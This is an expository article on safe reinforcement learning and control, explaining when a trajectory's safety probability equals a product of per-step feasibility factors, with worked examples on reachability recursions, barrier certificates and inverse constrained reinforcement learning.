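# Writing the safety of a trajectory as a product of per-step factors, and when this fails

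## When the probability that a whole trajectory is safe equals a product over its steps

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program by trial and error. The program acts, receives a numerical reward, and gradually shifts towards actions that earn more reward. Safe reinforcement learning also limits how the program may earn that reward. For example, a delivery robot should reach the door without hitting anyone. Researchers who train or check such systems need a number for the safety of a whole run. They commonly give each step a number between 0 and 1, multiply these numbers, and treat the product as the probability that the run is safe. The product can equal that probability exactly or be wrong by a factor of twenty, depending on what the per-step numbers mean and whether the dangers at different steps share a cause.

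### The equation and its parts

Subramanian, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence Aware Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, explain the idea with a car changing lanes. The state s_t at step t is the position and velocity of the car and the cars around it, and the action a_t is the car's acceleration and steering. A trajectory τ is the sequence s_0, a_0, s_1, a_1, ..., s_T, a_T, which has n = T + 1 steps. Ten seconds of driving at ten steps a second gives n = 100. A policy is the rule, possibly random, that the driver or program uses to pick an action in each state.

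The feasibility factor φ(s, a) is a number from 0 to 1 for one state-action pair, and its intended meaning is the probability that the step is safe. The trajectory safety score φ(τ) is the corresponding number for the whole trajectory. The product form ties them together:

φ(τ) = φ(s_0, a_0) × φ(s_1, a_1) × … × φ(s_T, a_T) = ∏ φ(s_t, a_t)

Subramanian and colleagues note that φ(τ) "does not have to decompose into a product". They offer the product for cases where someone can judge a trajectory one state-action pair at a time.

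The probability in φ(τ) covers whatever the states and actions leave uncertain about whether the trajectory was safe. The record of a trajectory is never complete. A cyclist may have been in the blind spot without appearing in the sensor data, or a tyre may have been worn. The rule may also be vague, so that one observer would object to a manoeuvre and another would not.

### Building the product in stages

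Give each step a label ψ_t that is 1 if the step is safe and 0 if it is not. For the product to make sense, the trajectory must count as safe exactly when every one of its steps does. Plenty of sensible rules break this. A standard that forgives a car for touching the lane marking, provided it is back in its lane within a second, passes some trajectories that contain a bad step. A standard for passenger comfort may fail a trip in which no single jolt was objectionable. Where the all-steps rule does hold,

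P(trajectory safe | τ) = P(ψ_0 = 1, ψ_1 = 1, …, ψ_T = 1 | τ)

The chain rule of probability splits the right-hand side into factors. For three steps the result is

P(ψ_0 = 1 | τ) × P(ψ_1 = 1 | ψ_0 = 1, τ) × P(ψ_2 = 1 | ψ_0 = 1, ψ_1 = 1, τ)

and in general

P(all safe | τ) = ∏ P(ψ_t = 1 | earlier steps safe, τ)

This is already a product over steps, and it doesn't assume that the steps are independent. But each factor is the probability that step t is safe given that all earlier steps were safe. If the probability that all earlier steps are safe is zero, that factor is undefined, though the probability for the whole trajectory is then zero anyway.

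Suppose the car's blind-spot sensor is dead on one trip in ten, and the recorded states don't reveal when it is. Every step of the lane change is unsafe if the sensor is dead and safe if it works. The chain rule's first factor is 0.9. If the first step is safe, the sensor must be working, so every later factor is 1 and the trajectory is safe with probability 0.9. Without conditioning on earlier steps, each step also has probability 0.9 of being safe, but multiplying those probabilities over ten steps would give 0.35.

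Getting from the chain rule to φ(s_t, a_t) takes some assumptions.

1. The labels are conditionally independent given the trajectory. Once an observer knows τ, learning that some steps are safe tells her nothing more about the others. Each factor then shrinks to P(ψ_t = 1 | τ). The dead sensor breaks this one.
2. Each label depends only on its own state and action. Without this, P(ψ_t = 1 | τ) could draw on anything in the trajectory, before or after step t. With it, the factor becomes φ_t(s_t, a_t). A rule that the driver must indicate for three seconds before turning the wheel breaks it, unless the state includes the time spent indicating.
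3. Time does not matter, so one function φ serves every step. A bus lane that is open to cars only after the rush hour breaks this, unless the state includes a clock.

The labels must be jointly independent; pairwise independence is not enough. For example, if two labels are independent fair coin flips and a third is 1 exactly when the first two agree, then any two of the three are independent, and each is 1 with probability 1/2. The product of the three probabilities is 1/8, but all three labels are 1 whenever the first two are, which happens with probability 1/4.

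The formula can also be exact when the steps are dependent. Suppose each step carries a 1% risk of picking up a nail, whatever happened before, and a punctured tyre makes that step and all later ones unsafe. The labels are then heavily dependent, but the chance that a step is safe, given that all earlier steps were safe, is always 0.99, so the ten-step product 0.99^10 = 0.904 is exact. Multiplying the steps' unconditional probabilities of being safe, which are 0.99, 0.99², 0.99³ and so on, gives the wrong answer, 0.575 over ten steps. An engineer who estimates φ from logged steps in a case like this should therefore leave out the steps that come after a failure, because including them would count the same puncture repeatedly.

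### Zeros and ones need no independence

Most of this doesn't matter when the trajectory determines every step's label. For example, if the rule is to stay on the road and the states show where the road is, each factor is 0 or 1. The product is then a logical "and", equal to 1 if every factor is 1 and 0 otherwise. The independence assumption holds automatically, because an event with probability 0 or 1 is independent of every other event. The product still requires that a trajectory be safe exactly when all its steps are safe, and that each step's label depend only on its own state and action.

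*Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Anwar, Malik and colleagues, 2021) is about inferring unstated constraints from the behaviour of experts who respect them. Anwar and colleagues write a trajectory's 0/1 feasibility as the product of the 0/1 feasibilities of its steps. They call constraints of this form Markovian, meaning that a step's feasibility does not depend on past states and actions. Because a learning algorithm needs a smoother function, they then replace each 0/1 value with the output of a classifier, which lies strictly between 0 and 1.

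Later papers gave fractional factors a probabilistic meaning. *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2022) takes φ(s, a) to be the probability that the action is safe in that state, and sets the cost of a trajectory to 1 − ∏ φ(s_t, a_t). In *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024), the product "denotes the probability that the trajectory τ is safe". The formula is unchanged, but with fractional factors it needs an assumption that it did not need with zeros and ones. Either the steps' safety labels are independent given the trajectory, or each factor is already the probability that a step is safe given that all earlier steps were safe.

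The product is often criticised as too severe. *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints* (Papadopoulos and Vouros, 2026) calls it very strict, because a single step unlike anything the experts did can bring the score of the whole trajectory close to zero, and an agent trained on such scores may become very conservative. Any correct calculation under the all-steps rule would also give a near-zero result when one step's probability of being safe is near zero, because the probability that every step is safe can never exceed the probability that the worst step is safe, whatever the dependence between steps. Multiplication does add some severity of its own, because small doubts accumulate. For example, a hundred factors of 0.99 give 0.366. This added severity can be an artefact of assuming independence.

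### Two tests for a score of unknown origin

A neural network or a panel of people may score whole trajectories without giving a formula. Two checks show whether such a score could be a product of per-step factors.

For the swap test, let x1 and y1 be two state-action pairs that can occur at the first step, and x2 and y2 two that can occur at the second. Write φ(x1, x2) for the score of the trajectory that consists of x1 and then x2. If the score is a product, then

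φ(x1, x2) φ(y1, y2) = φ(x1, y2) φ(y1, x2)

because both sides contain the same four factors in a different order.

Suppose a driver merges twice, each time into either a wide gap or a tight one. Two wide gaps score 0.99, one of each scores 0.95 in either order, and two tight gaps score 0.60, because observers tolerate one tight merge but not two. The swap test compares 0.99 × 0.60 = 0.594 with 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.9025. These differ, so no per-step factors can reproduce all four scores. A product that matched the other three scores would give two tight gaps about 0.91.

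When all scores are positive and every combination of steps can occur, passing the test is also sufficient. To see this for two steps, pick any reference trajectory (r1, r2). The swap test with y1 = r1 and y2 = r2, divided through by φ(r1, r2), becomes

φ(x1, x2) = φ(x1, r2) × [φ(r1, x2) / φ(r1, r2)]

The first part depends only on the first step, and the bracket depends only on the second. Either may exceed 1, but because no trajectory scores above 1, we can bring both into the range from 0 to 1 by dividing one by a suitable constant and multiplying the other by it. For longer trajectories, the test is to swap the entry at one step between two trajectories, keep the other entries fixed, and repeat this for every step.

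The condition about combinations matters in practice because many combinations are physically impossible. A car cannot be in the left lane at one step and two lanes over at the next. Suppose only three of the four two-step trajectories are possible, with scores φ(x1, x2) = 0.9, φ(x1, y2) = 0.3 and φ(y1, y2) = 0.9. Because (y1, x2) is impossible, no swap is available and the test finds no violation. Yet the factor for x2 would have to be at least 2.7, and a probability cannot exceed 1.

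Passing the test also does not show that the labels are independent or that the factors are the steps' own probabilities. With the hidden dead sensor, every trajectory scores 0.9, and a constant score passes every swap. This score can be written as a product, for instance with a factor of 0.9 for the first step and 1 for each of the others, but not as the product of the steps' own probabilities, which are each 0.9.

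The order test applies when the same φ is used at every step. Multiplication ignores order, so the score cannot change when the same state-action pairs occur in a different sequence. If checking the mirror and then steering scores higher than the reverse, with the same two pairs in both cases, a product with one shared φ cannot produce these scores. A product with a separate φ_t for each step might. The merging driver's scores pass the order test because they are the same in either order, but they fail the swap test, so the two tests detect different faults.

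### How far dependence can move the answer

When the labels may depend on each other in any way at all, the per-step probabilities still confine the answer to a range. If each of n steps is safe with probability p, then

max(0, 1 − n(1 − p)) ≤ P(all safe) ≤ p

The upper limit holds because all the steps cannot be safe more often than one of them is. The lower limit comes from Boole's inequality, also known as the union bound: the chance that at least one step is unsafe is at most the sum of the separate chances, n(1 − p). Both ends can occur. The top is reality when the unsafe steps all fall in the same unlucky runs, as with the dead sensor. The bottom is reality when no run ever contains more than one unsafe step. For p = 0.999:

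| Steps n | Lowest possible | With independence | Highest possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.990 | 0.990 | 0.999 |
| 100 | 0.900 | 0.905 | 0.999 |
| 1,000 | 0 | 0.368 | 0.999 |
| 5,000 | 0 | 0.007 | 0.999 |

If each step has a 0.1% risk of being unsafe, independence gives nearly the highest possible risk for a 100-step run, because two unsafe steps in one run would be rare and the separate risks nearly add up. Under independence 9.5% of runs are unsafe, against 0.1% if the failures always coincide. At 5,000 steps the per-step risk alone barely constrains the risk for the run, which could be anywhere from 0.1% to 100%.

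Researchers in robot motion planning have measured how this affects real calculations. They compute the probability that a robot hits something along a planned path from the collision probabilities at points on the path. *Real-Time Stochastic Kinodynamic Motion Planning via Multiobjective Search on GPUs* (2016) sets out the usual formulas. One adds the collision probabilities, which gives the union bound. Another multiplies the probabilities of avoiding collision at each point as if they were independent. A third multiplies probabilities of avoiding collision that are each conditional on no earlier collision, as in the chain rule. The planned path is fixed, and the robot's actual states are uncertain because noise pushes it off that path, but the algebra for combining points is the same.

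*Monte Carlo Motion Planning for Robot Trajectory Optimization Under Uncertainty* (Janson, Schmerling and Pavone, 2015) compares these formulas with the true collision risk, estimated by simulating the noisy robot many times and counting collisions. The target risk was 1%. For a simple robot on a plane, the true risk averaged 1.01% over 400 planning runs, while the independence product gave 20.35% and the sum gave 22.67%. A product whose terms were conditional on earlier safety gave 2.04%, which is still twice the true risk. The chain rule is exact, but its conditional terms are hard to compute, and the planners approximate them with Gaussian (bell-curve) distributions.

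The independence product becomes less accurate as more points along a path are added, because a robot close to a wall at one point is still close to it a centimetre later, and the extra points mostly repeat the same danger. If the risk at every point is at least some small ε, then k points give a total risk of at least 1 − (1 − ε)^k, which approaches 1 as k grows, for any path. Shorter time steps distort a driving score in the same way. If a one-second step has a factor of 0.98, then under independence each of ten tenth-second steps must have a factor of 0.98^(1/10), or about 0.998, so φ is hard to interpret unless the step length is stated.

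The independence product overstated the danger in the robot example, but it is not guaranteed to do so. Janson and colleagues point out that the sum never understates the risk at the points it combines, while the products can. The table shows a small understatement, with a safety probability of 0.905 under independence and 0.900 at worst.

Whether independence is a fair assumption depends on where the danger comes from. Paiola, Grioli and Bicchi (2023), in *On The Evaluation of Collision Probability along a Path*, describe some everyday cases:

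- A robot works in a mine where rocks fall at random. What could hit it at one moment has little to do with what could hit it at the next, and the independence product models this fairly well. The same goes for a stream of people moving much faster than the robot.
- A robot crosses a warehouse with a pillar whose position is fixed but uncertain. All the uncertainty sits in one unknown fact. The risk is the chance that the pillar stands anywhere in the strip of floor the robot sweeps, and sweeping the same spot twice adds nothing.
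- A boat crosses a minefield. At each step only the newly covered water matters, so the factors are conditional on having come through the water behind. The trip back is not automatically safe, because the mines drift.

Paiola and colleagues describe a spectrum from total independence, as with falling rocks, to total dependence, as with the fixed pillar. A dead sensor belongs at the dependent end, as does an error in the learned φ if the same error affects every step.

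### The score of one trajectory and the safety of a policy

So far the trajectory has been given. A policy produces many different trajectories, because the traffic varies and because the policy may choose at random. The probability that policy π yields a particular one is

P_π(τ) = μ(s_0) ∏ π(a_t | s_t) P(s_{t+1} | s_t, a_t)

where μ(s_0) is the probability of starting in s_0, π(a_t | s_t) the probability of the chosen action, and P(s_{t+1} | s_t, a_t) the probability of the next state. At the last step there is no next state and that term drops out. This too is a product over steps, but its factors measure how likely the trajectory is to happen, whereas those of φ(τ) measure how likely it is to be safe. The safety of the policy combines them as an average:

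safety of π = Σ_τ P_π(τ) φ(τ)

with an integral in place of the sum when states are continuous. If nine lane changes in ten score 0.999 and the tenth scores 0.5, the policy's safety is 0.949. No single trajectory has that score.

The distinction between the safety of a trajectory and the safety of a policy is clearest when each factor is 0 or 1. Schmid and Lygeros (2022), in *Probabilistic Reachability and Invariance Computation of Stochastic Systems using Linear Programming*, write the safety of one trajectory as a product that is 1 if every state lies in a safe set and 0 otherwise. The safety of the policy is the expected value of that product, which can be any number from 0 to 1. The only randomness here is in which trajectory occurs.

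An average of products is generally not the product of the averages. Suppose a short manoeuvre has two steps, and the road is dry on half of all days and wet on the other half. Each step has a factor of 1 on dry days and 0.5 on wet days. The policy's safety is (1 + 0.25) / 2 = 0.625, but averaging each step first gives 0.75, and 0.75 × 0.75 = 0.5625. Multiplying the factors for a given day gives the exact safety for that day, but multiplying their averages gives the wrong value for the policy. The robot planners had the same problem, because the collision risk at a point is already an average over all the places the robot might be.

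Designers who want a safety guarantee usually want it for the policy. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning (2024)* describes one common version, the joint chance constraint, which requires the probability that a trajectory produced by the policy ever enters an unsafe state to stay below a threshold. In *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026) equivalently require that every state be in the safe set with probability at least 1 − δ, and they stress that this differs from limiting expected cumulative cost. Suppose each unsafe step costs 1. One policy takes exactly one unsafe step in every run, while another takes a hundred unsafe steps in one run out of a hundred and none in the rest. Both have an expected cost of 1 per run, but the first policy never completes a safe run and the second does so 99% of the time.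 However, if the expected number of unsafe steps is below δ, the probability of any unsafe step is also below δ.

Taking logarithms similarly gives a bound in only one direction. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* pairs the product with the cost −Σ log φ(s_t, a_t), which equals −log φ(τ). If the average of this cost over a policy's trajectories is at most b, the policy's safety is at least e^(−b), by Jensen's inequality. But high safety does not limit the average cost. A policy that scores 1 on 999 trajectories in a thousand and 0 on the last has a safety of 0.999 and an infinite average cost.

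## Staying inside a known safe set: a product that is exact, inside an average

Many safety requirements come down to a set of acceptable states that the system must not leave. An aircraft should keep a minimum distance from other aircraft, and a heated room should stay within a temperature band. If A is the set of acceptable states, the feasibility factor of a step is 1_A(s_t), which is 1 if s_t lies in A and 0 if it does not. With factors of 0 and 1 the product is exact for each trajectory, so the safety of a policy that runs from step 0 to step T is the average

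E[1_A(s_0) × 1_A(s_1) × … × 1_A(s_T)]

taken over the trajectories that the policy produces.

*Probabilistic Reachability and Safety for Controlled Discrete Time Stochastic Hybrid Systems* (Abate, Prandini and colleagues, 2008) shows how to compute this average and find the policy that maximizes it. Control engineers call the subject stochastic reachability, because the danger is that a randomly disturbed system will reach a bad state. The running example is a building in which only one room can be heated at a time. The state is each room's temperature and which heater is on. Heat leaks between rooms and to the outside, random disturbances change the temperatures, and a command to switch heaters may fail. The controller has to keep every room within its temperature band for a fixed number of steps.

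### The backward recursion

Averaging over trajectories one by one is infeasible for long runs. With just two possible next states at each step, a hundred steps allow 2^100 trajectories. The recursion avoids enumerating them by working backwards from the last step.

Let V_k(s) be the probability that the system stays in A from step k to step T, given that it is in state s at step k. At the last step only the current state matters, so V_T(s) = 1_A(s). For an earlier step, split the product into the factor for step k and the factors for everything after it. The state s is given, so its factor is a constant and comes out of the average. Then group the possible futures by their next state s′. If the system is Markovian, meaning that the current state and action fix the probabilities of the next state whatever happened before, the probability of staying safe from s′ onwards is V_{k+1}(s′), however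 the system got there. Hence

V_k(s) = 1_A(s) × E[V_{k+1}(s′) | s]

If the controller can choose its action a, the best achievable safety is

V_k(s) = 1_A(s) × max_a E[V_{k+1}(s′) | s, a]

The recursion requires the Markov property, but the safety of different steps need not be independent. In the heating example, the disturbances must be independent from one time step to the next, because otherwise past temperatures would help predict future ones even when the current temperatures are known. Disturbances in different rooms at the same time step can still be correlated. The dead blind-spot sensor breaks the Markov property unless the state includes the sensor's condition.

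### A system with three states

Consider a machine that is good, risky or failed. From good, it stays good with probability 0.9 and turns risky with probability 0.1. From risky, it turns good with probability 0.5, stays risky with probability 0.3 and fails with probability 0.2. A failed machine never recovers. The safe set contains good and risky, and for now there are no actions to choose.

With no steps left, both safe states have a value of 1. With one step left, good still has a value of 1, because it cannot fail in one step, and risky has a value of 0.8. Each further row of the table averages the values in the row above it:

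| Steps left | Safety from good | Safety from risky |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.8 |
| 2 | 0.98 | 0.74 |
| 3 | 0.956 | 0.712 |

For instance, the bottom entry for good is 0.9 × 0.98 + 0.1 × 0.74 = 0.956.

Multiplying the probabilities that the machine is safe at each step does not give the same answer. A machine that starts in the good state is safe at steps 1, 2 and 3 with probabilities 1, 0.98 and 0.956. Their product is 0.937, which is too low, because a machine that fails at step 2 is still in the failed state at step 3 and the product counts that failure twice. Over ten steps, the true probability of staying safe is 0.796, while the product of the ten separate probabilities is 0.329.

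The chain rule gives the correct factors, each conditional on safety so far. They are 1, 0.98 and 0.956 / 0.98 = 0.9755, and they multiply to 0.956. The last factor is below 1 because a fraction 0.12 / 0.98 of the machines still running at step 2 are risky, and a fifth of those fail at the next step.

The average therefore has to stay outside the product, as it did for the wet and dry roads. Multiplying the separate probabilities can also overstate the safety. If a failed machine always returned to good at the next step, these probabilities would be 1, 0.98 and 0.976, and their product would be 0.9565, slightly above the true answer. That answer would still be 0.956, because the zero factor at the moment of failure makes the product for the whole trajectory zero, whatever happens later.

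### Choosing actions

Suppose that an operator with a risky machine can throttle it back instead of carrying on. A throttled machine fails with probability 0.1 and otherwise stays risky. With one step left, throttling gives a safety of 0.9 and carrying on gives 0.8. With two steps left, throttling is still safer, at 0.81 against 0.77. With three steps left, carrying on is safer, at 0.738 against 0.729, because there is now enough time to benefit from returning to the good state. The safest action can therefore depend on the time remaining as well as on the state. For a machine that starts out good, choosing the safest action at each step raises three-step safety from 0.956 to 0.972.

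Optimizing one step at a time works because raising the probability of safety from any next state never lowers the probability of safety now. The operator can therefore choose the best action for the last step, then for the step before it, and so on. Abate and colleagues prove this for continuous states too, where a safest policy may not exist because the probability of safety can approach an upper limit without reaching it. With finitely many actions, a safest policy always exists.

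Replacing the maximum with a minimum gives the probability of staying safe under the least safe policy, which is a lower bound for a controller that nobody trusts. Schmid and Lygeros use this version to find the starting states from which every policy stays safe with at least a required probability. In the throttling example, the least safe policy still keeps a good machine running for three steps with probability 0.954.

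The recursion also separates states that are acceptable now from states that are acceptable as starting points. The good and risky states both lie in A, but if the operator tolerates a 5% risk over three steps, only the good state is an acceptable starting point. A machine that starts there stays within the limit even without throttling, while no choice of actions keeps a risky machine within it.

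### Reaching a target before leaving the safe set

A controller that only has to stay safe may never complete its task. An aircraft, for example, must also reach its destination, so engineers often want to know the probability that the system reaches a target set G, which lies inside A, before it leaves A. Summers and Lygeros extended the theory to this reach-avoid problem in *Verification of discrete time stochastic hybrid systems* (2010).

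No single product of per-step factors can express whether a trajectory reaches the target. Take a trajectory with two steps, each either in the target or in a safe state outside it. The trajectory scores 1 if at least one step is in the target, and 0 otherwise. The swap test requires the scores of target–target and outside–outside to have the same product as the scores of target–outside and outside–target. The first product is 1 × 0 = 0 and the second is 1 × 1 = 1, so the test fails.

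A sum of products does work. For each possible arrival time j, multiply factors that check that the system was in A but outside G at every step before j, and then a factor that checks that it is in G at step j. A trajectory has only one first arrival, so at most one of these products equals 1 and the others are 0. Averaging and adding gives

P(reach G before leaving A) = Σ_j E[1_{A∖G}(s_0) × … × 1_{A∖G}(s_{j−1}) × 1_G(s_j)]

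where A∖G is the part of A outside the target and j runs from 0 to T. For j = 0 only the last factor is present.

Suppose the original machine, without throttling, starts in the risky state, and the target is to return it to the good state within three steps. It first gets there at step one with probability 0.5, at step two with probability 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15, and at step three with probability 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.045. The total probability is 0.695.

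The recursion performs this sum without listing the arrival times. It starts from V_T(s) = 1_G(s), and for earlier steps

V_k(s) = 1_G(s) + 1_{A∖G}(s) × max_a E[V_{k+1}(s′) | s, a]

A state in the target G has a value of 1, a state outside A has a value of 0, and any other state has the average value of the next state under the best action. A trajectory that reaches G and then leaves A still counts as a success, so requiring safety after arrival needs a different formula.

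If there is no deadline, V no longer depends on the step. For the risky machine the equation becomes V = 0.5 + 0.3V, so V = 0.714. In *Maximizing the Probability of Attaining a Target Prior to Extinction*, Chatterjee, Cinquemani and Lygeros (2009) prove that in this setting some optimal policy does not depend on the step. They assume some continuity conditions, and that under every policy the system eventually reaches the target or leaves the safe set. The second assumption excludes, for example, a system that can wait in one safe state forever. If waiting were the only option there, the equation for that state would be V = V, which any number satisfies.

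We can also write the same probability as an expected sum. The system receives a reward of 1 when it first enters the target, then moves to an extra state where it receives no further reward. The expected total reward equals the probability of reaching the target. *Quantitative Model-Checking of Controlled Discrete-Time Markov Processes* (Tkachev, Mereacre and colleagues, 2014) uses this conversion to apply the existing theory of additive costs. It also handles more complicated requirements by running an automaton, a small machine that tracks progress towards the requirement, alongside the system. The problem then becomes one of visiting some set of states at least once, or infinitely often.

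### When the controller cannot see the state

All of this assumes that the controller knows the current state. Often it has only noisy measurements and must choose its actions from the record of past measurements and actions. For problems with additive rewards, the standard approach is to replace this record with a belief, which is the probability of each possible current state given that record. Lesser and Oishi (2014), in *Reachability for Partially Observable Discrete Time Stochastic Hybrid Systems*, explain that the belief is not enough when the goal is a product, because it omits whether the system has already been outside A.

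Suppose a thermostat is about to make its last decision of the night. Given its readings, the room is at the cold edge of the band with probability 0.6 and at the warm edge with probability 0.4. Heating would keep a cold room in the band but push a warm one out, and not heating would do the reverse. Based on this belief alone, heating looks better. But suppose most histories that end at the cold edge also dipped below the band earlier, so the probability that the room is cold now and has been in the band all night is 0.1. For a warm room, the corresponding probability is 0.4. Then the whole night is safe with probability 0.1 if the thermostat heats and 0.4 if it doesn't.

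The controller should therefore remember, for each state s, the probability w_k(s) that the system is now in s and was in A at every earlier step. After action a and a new measurement y, the update is

w_{k+1}(s′) ∝ P(y | s′) × Σ_s w_k(s) 1_A(s) P(s′ | s, a)

where the omitted constant is the same for every s′. Trajectories that have left A drop out of the sum, so the controller plans only for those it can still save. A controller that sees the state exactly has no use for this extra memory. If it has seen the system leave A, the trajectory has already failed, and otherwise V_k(s) is all it needs.

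Other researchers had avoided the product by adding a flag to the state. The flag is 1 as long as the system has stayed in A, and the controller receives a single reward at the end if the flag is still 1 and the last state is in A. This makes the reward additive, so an ordinary belief suffices, but it must cover the state and the flag jointly. Lesser and Oishi show that this belief contains essentially the same information as the one in the product version.

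They also warn that an analysis that wrongly assumes perfect knowledge of the state may overestimate safety. In the thermostat example, a controller that knew the temperature could save every night that was still safe, for a total of 0.5, but the real controller can achieve only 0.4. A designer also cannot assume that it is best to estimate the state and then act as if the estimate were correct. In the example, the most likely state was "cold", and acting on it gave the worse result.

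The computation is much harder than in the fully observed case. Lesser and Oishi (2014) gave what they describe as the first numerical results, for a temperature regulation problem, in *Computational Techniques for Reachability Analysis*. With finitely many actions and measurements, each plan has a value that is linear in the belief, and the best achievable safety is the highest of these values. But the number of candidate plans grows very quickly. With only two actions and two possible measurements, there are 2 plans for one step, 128 for three and about two billion for five. Lesser and Oishi therefore keep only the best plans for a chosen sample of beliefs. Discarding plans can lower the computed safety but cannot raise it, so apart from other numerical errors, the result does not overestimate the best achievable safety.

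### Computing the answer, or bounding it

Even with a visible state, continuous systems need approximation. Schmid and Lygeros tested two methods on a robot that must reach one corner of a 50-by-50-metre room without hitting any walls. At each step the robot turns, with some random error, and drives three metres. The first method divides the room into one-metre squares and the robot's directions into 18, estimates the transition probabilities from 1,000 simulated moves for each combination, and runs the reach-avoid recursion for 100 steps. The second represents V as a weighted sum of 225 smooth bumps and fits the weights by linear programming.

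The smooth version generally gave higher probabilities of success than the grid, and the method may be part of the reason. The linear program finds the lowest function that satisfies V_k(s) ≥ E[V_{k+1}(s′) | s, a] for every action, with the appropriate values at the target and outside A. Any function that satisfies this everywhere lies on or above the true probability. With few bumps available, even the lowest candidate may lie well above it, which would overstate safety.

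The grid was also faster. For 20 steps, a 100-by-100 grid took 90 seconds on a laptop and a 25-by-25 grid took 4 seconds. The smooth method took 27 seconds with 25 bumps and 5,355 seconds with 400. Much of the difference arose because the grid method computed its transition probabilities once and stored them. But the number of grid cells grows exponentially with the number of coordinates. With 100 points per coordinate, a robot on a floor needs 10,000 cells, while a drone with three position and three velocity coordinates needs a trillion.

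Barrier certificates avoid the grid, but they give a bound instead of the exact answer. A barrier certificate is a function B(s) that is at least 0 everywhere and at least 1 outside A, and whose expected value rises by at most some β per step while the system is in A. If such a function exists, the probability of leaving A within T steps is at most B(s_0) + Tβ.

The proof works backwards through the recursion, using an inequality. Let W_k(s) = 1 − V_k(s) be the probability of a violation from step k onwards. At the last step, W_T is 1 outside A and 0 inside, so W_T is at most B. Each earlier step adds at most β to the bound inside A, and the bound is already at least 1 outside A.

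The three-state machine has a certificate with B = 0 for good, 0.25 for risky and 1 for failed, and β = 0.025. From good, the expected next value is 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.025. From risky, it is 0.3 × 0.25 + 0.2 = 0.275, which is also a rise of 0.025. Starting from good, the probability of failure is therefore at most 0.075 over three steps and 0.25 over ten. The true probabilities are 0.044 and 0.204.

Chen, Li and Yin (2025), in *On the Construction of Barrier Certificates*, use this link with the recursion to loosen the conditions on B. They allow a scaling constant α, so that the expected next value must be at most B(s)/α + β, and the bound becomes

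B(s_0) α^(−T) + β (1 + α^(−1) + … + α^(−(T−1)))

Outside A the true probability of violation is 1, so the bound there must be at least 1. Earlier methods ensured this by restricting α and β. Chen and colleagues observe that, at any unsafe state, the bound only rises or only falls as the number of remaining steps grows, so it is enough to check the bound at the fewest and the most remaining steps. A computer then searches for a suitable polynomial B. This search requires the system's dynamics to be polynomial too.

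In the main test, a number starts at −0.9 and is multiplied at each of 50 steps by a random factor between −1.5 and 0.5. The safe set is the interval from −1 to 1, and the exact probability of leaving it is 0.2321. The best new certificate gives a bound of 0.5891, compared with 0.5903 for the best from the older conditions, so almost the whole gap to the true value remains. The improvement is larger when α is badly chosen. At α = 1.01, the new bound is 0.5915 and the older one is 0.7428. In a second example, a random walk, the new conditions did not tighten the bounds.

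Reach-avoid problems need a lower bound on the probability of success, which the usual certificates cannot provide. Chen and colleagues derive one from the reach-avoid recursion. In the same system, with the interval from −0.6 to 0.6 as the target, the exact probability of success is 0.7708. Their lower bound rises from 0.2027 with polynomials of degree 2 to 0.6080 with degree 14, compared with 0.1591 and 0.5732 for an earlier method. The exact probabilities of success and of leaving the safe set add up to slightly more than 1 because some trajectories reach the target and then leave the safe set.

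## Learning forbidden actions from demonstrations: from yes/no factors to fractions

Often nobody can write down the safe set. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* gives the example of merging on a highway, where the safe gap depends on the weather, the speed and the congestion. A good driver judges that gap well but would struggle to put it into a formula. Inverse constrained reinforcement learning tries to recover such rules from demonstrations by an expert who obeys them. The reward, such as arriving quickly, is already known, so if the expert passes up a faster route, a constraint probably forbids it.

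The reward has to be known because, without it, we can't tell whether a driver who never uses a certain bridge is following a rule or dislikes the bridge. Liu and colleagues point out that many combinations of reward and constraint explain the same demonstrations. Researchers therefore usually fix the reward and look for the smallest set of constraints that explains the behavior that the reward doesn't explain.

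### The most likely prohibitions

Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turned this into a statistical problem. They assume that the expert favours trajectories with high reward but does not always pick the best one. If actions have no random effects, the probability of a trajectory τ is

P(τ) = exp(β r(τ)) × 1(τ feasible) / Z

Here r(τ) is the total reward, and 1(τ feasible) is 1 if τ contains no forbidden step and 0 if it does. The number β describes how closely the expert keeps to the best trajectories. At β = 0 all feasible trajectories are equally likely. Z is the sum of the numerator over all trajectories, which makes the probabilities add up to 1.

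Suppose three routes lead to work, with a reward of −1 for the bridge, −2 for the tunnel and −3 for the ring road, and let β = 1. If nothing is forbidden, a driver takes the ring road with probability 0.09. Forbidding the tunnel raises this to 0.12, forbidding the bridge raises it to 0.27, and forbidding both raises it to 1. If a driver takes the ring road every day, that is strong evidence that something is forbidden, and the bridge is the best single candidate. In general, a constraint that leaves every demonstration feasible changes their probabilities only through the normalizer Z. The most likely constraint is the one that removes the most probability while keeping every demonstration feasible.

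Taken literally, this criterion forbids every state-action pair that the expert never used. Scobee and Sastry avoid that with a greedy search. Each candidate constraint forbids one state, one action or one feature of a step, such as driving on grass. For each candidate, they compute the share of trajectories that would violate it if the expert obeyed only the constraints found so far. The search adds the candidate with the largest share among those that no demonstration violates, then recomputes the shares and repeats. It stops when the next candidate would barely improve the match between predicted and observed trajectories. Two constraints chosen this way are guaranteed to rule out at least 75% as much probability as the best possible pair, and the guarantee never falls below 63% for larger sets.

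In a simulated 9-by-9 grid with 100 demonstrations, the search found a forbidden feature, a forbidden action and forbidden states, but missed a ban on moving diagonally up and to the left. Demonstrations carry almost no information about a prohibition that leaves the expert no worse off, and these agents would hardly ever have made that move anyway, because they were crossing from the bottom-left corner to the bottom-right.

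Scobee and Sastry also recorded 16 volunteers walking around an obstacle on the floor, after first estimating the reward from walks through the empty space. The search detected the obstacle, but it missed some of the squares the obstacle covered and wrongly marked three others.

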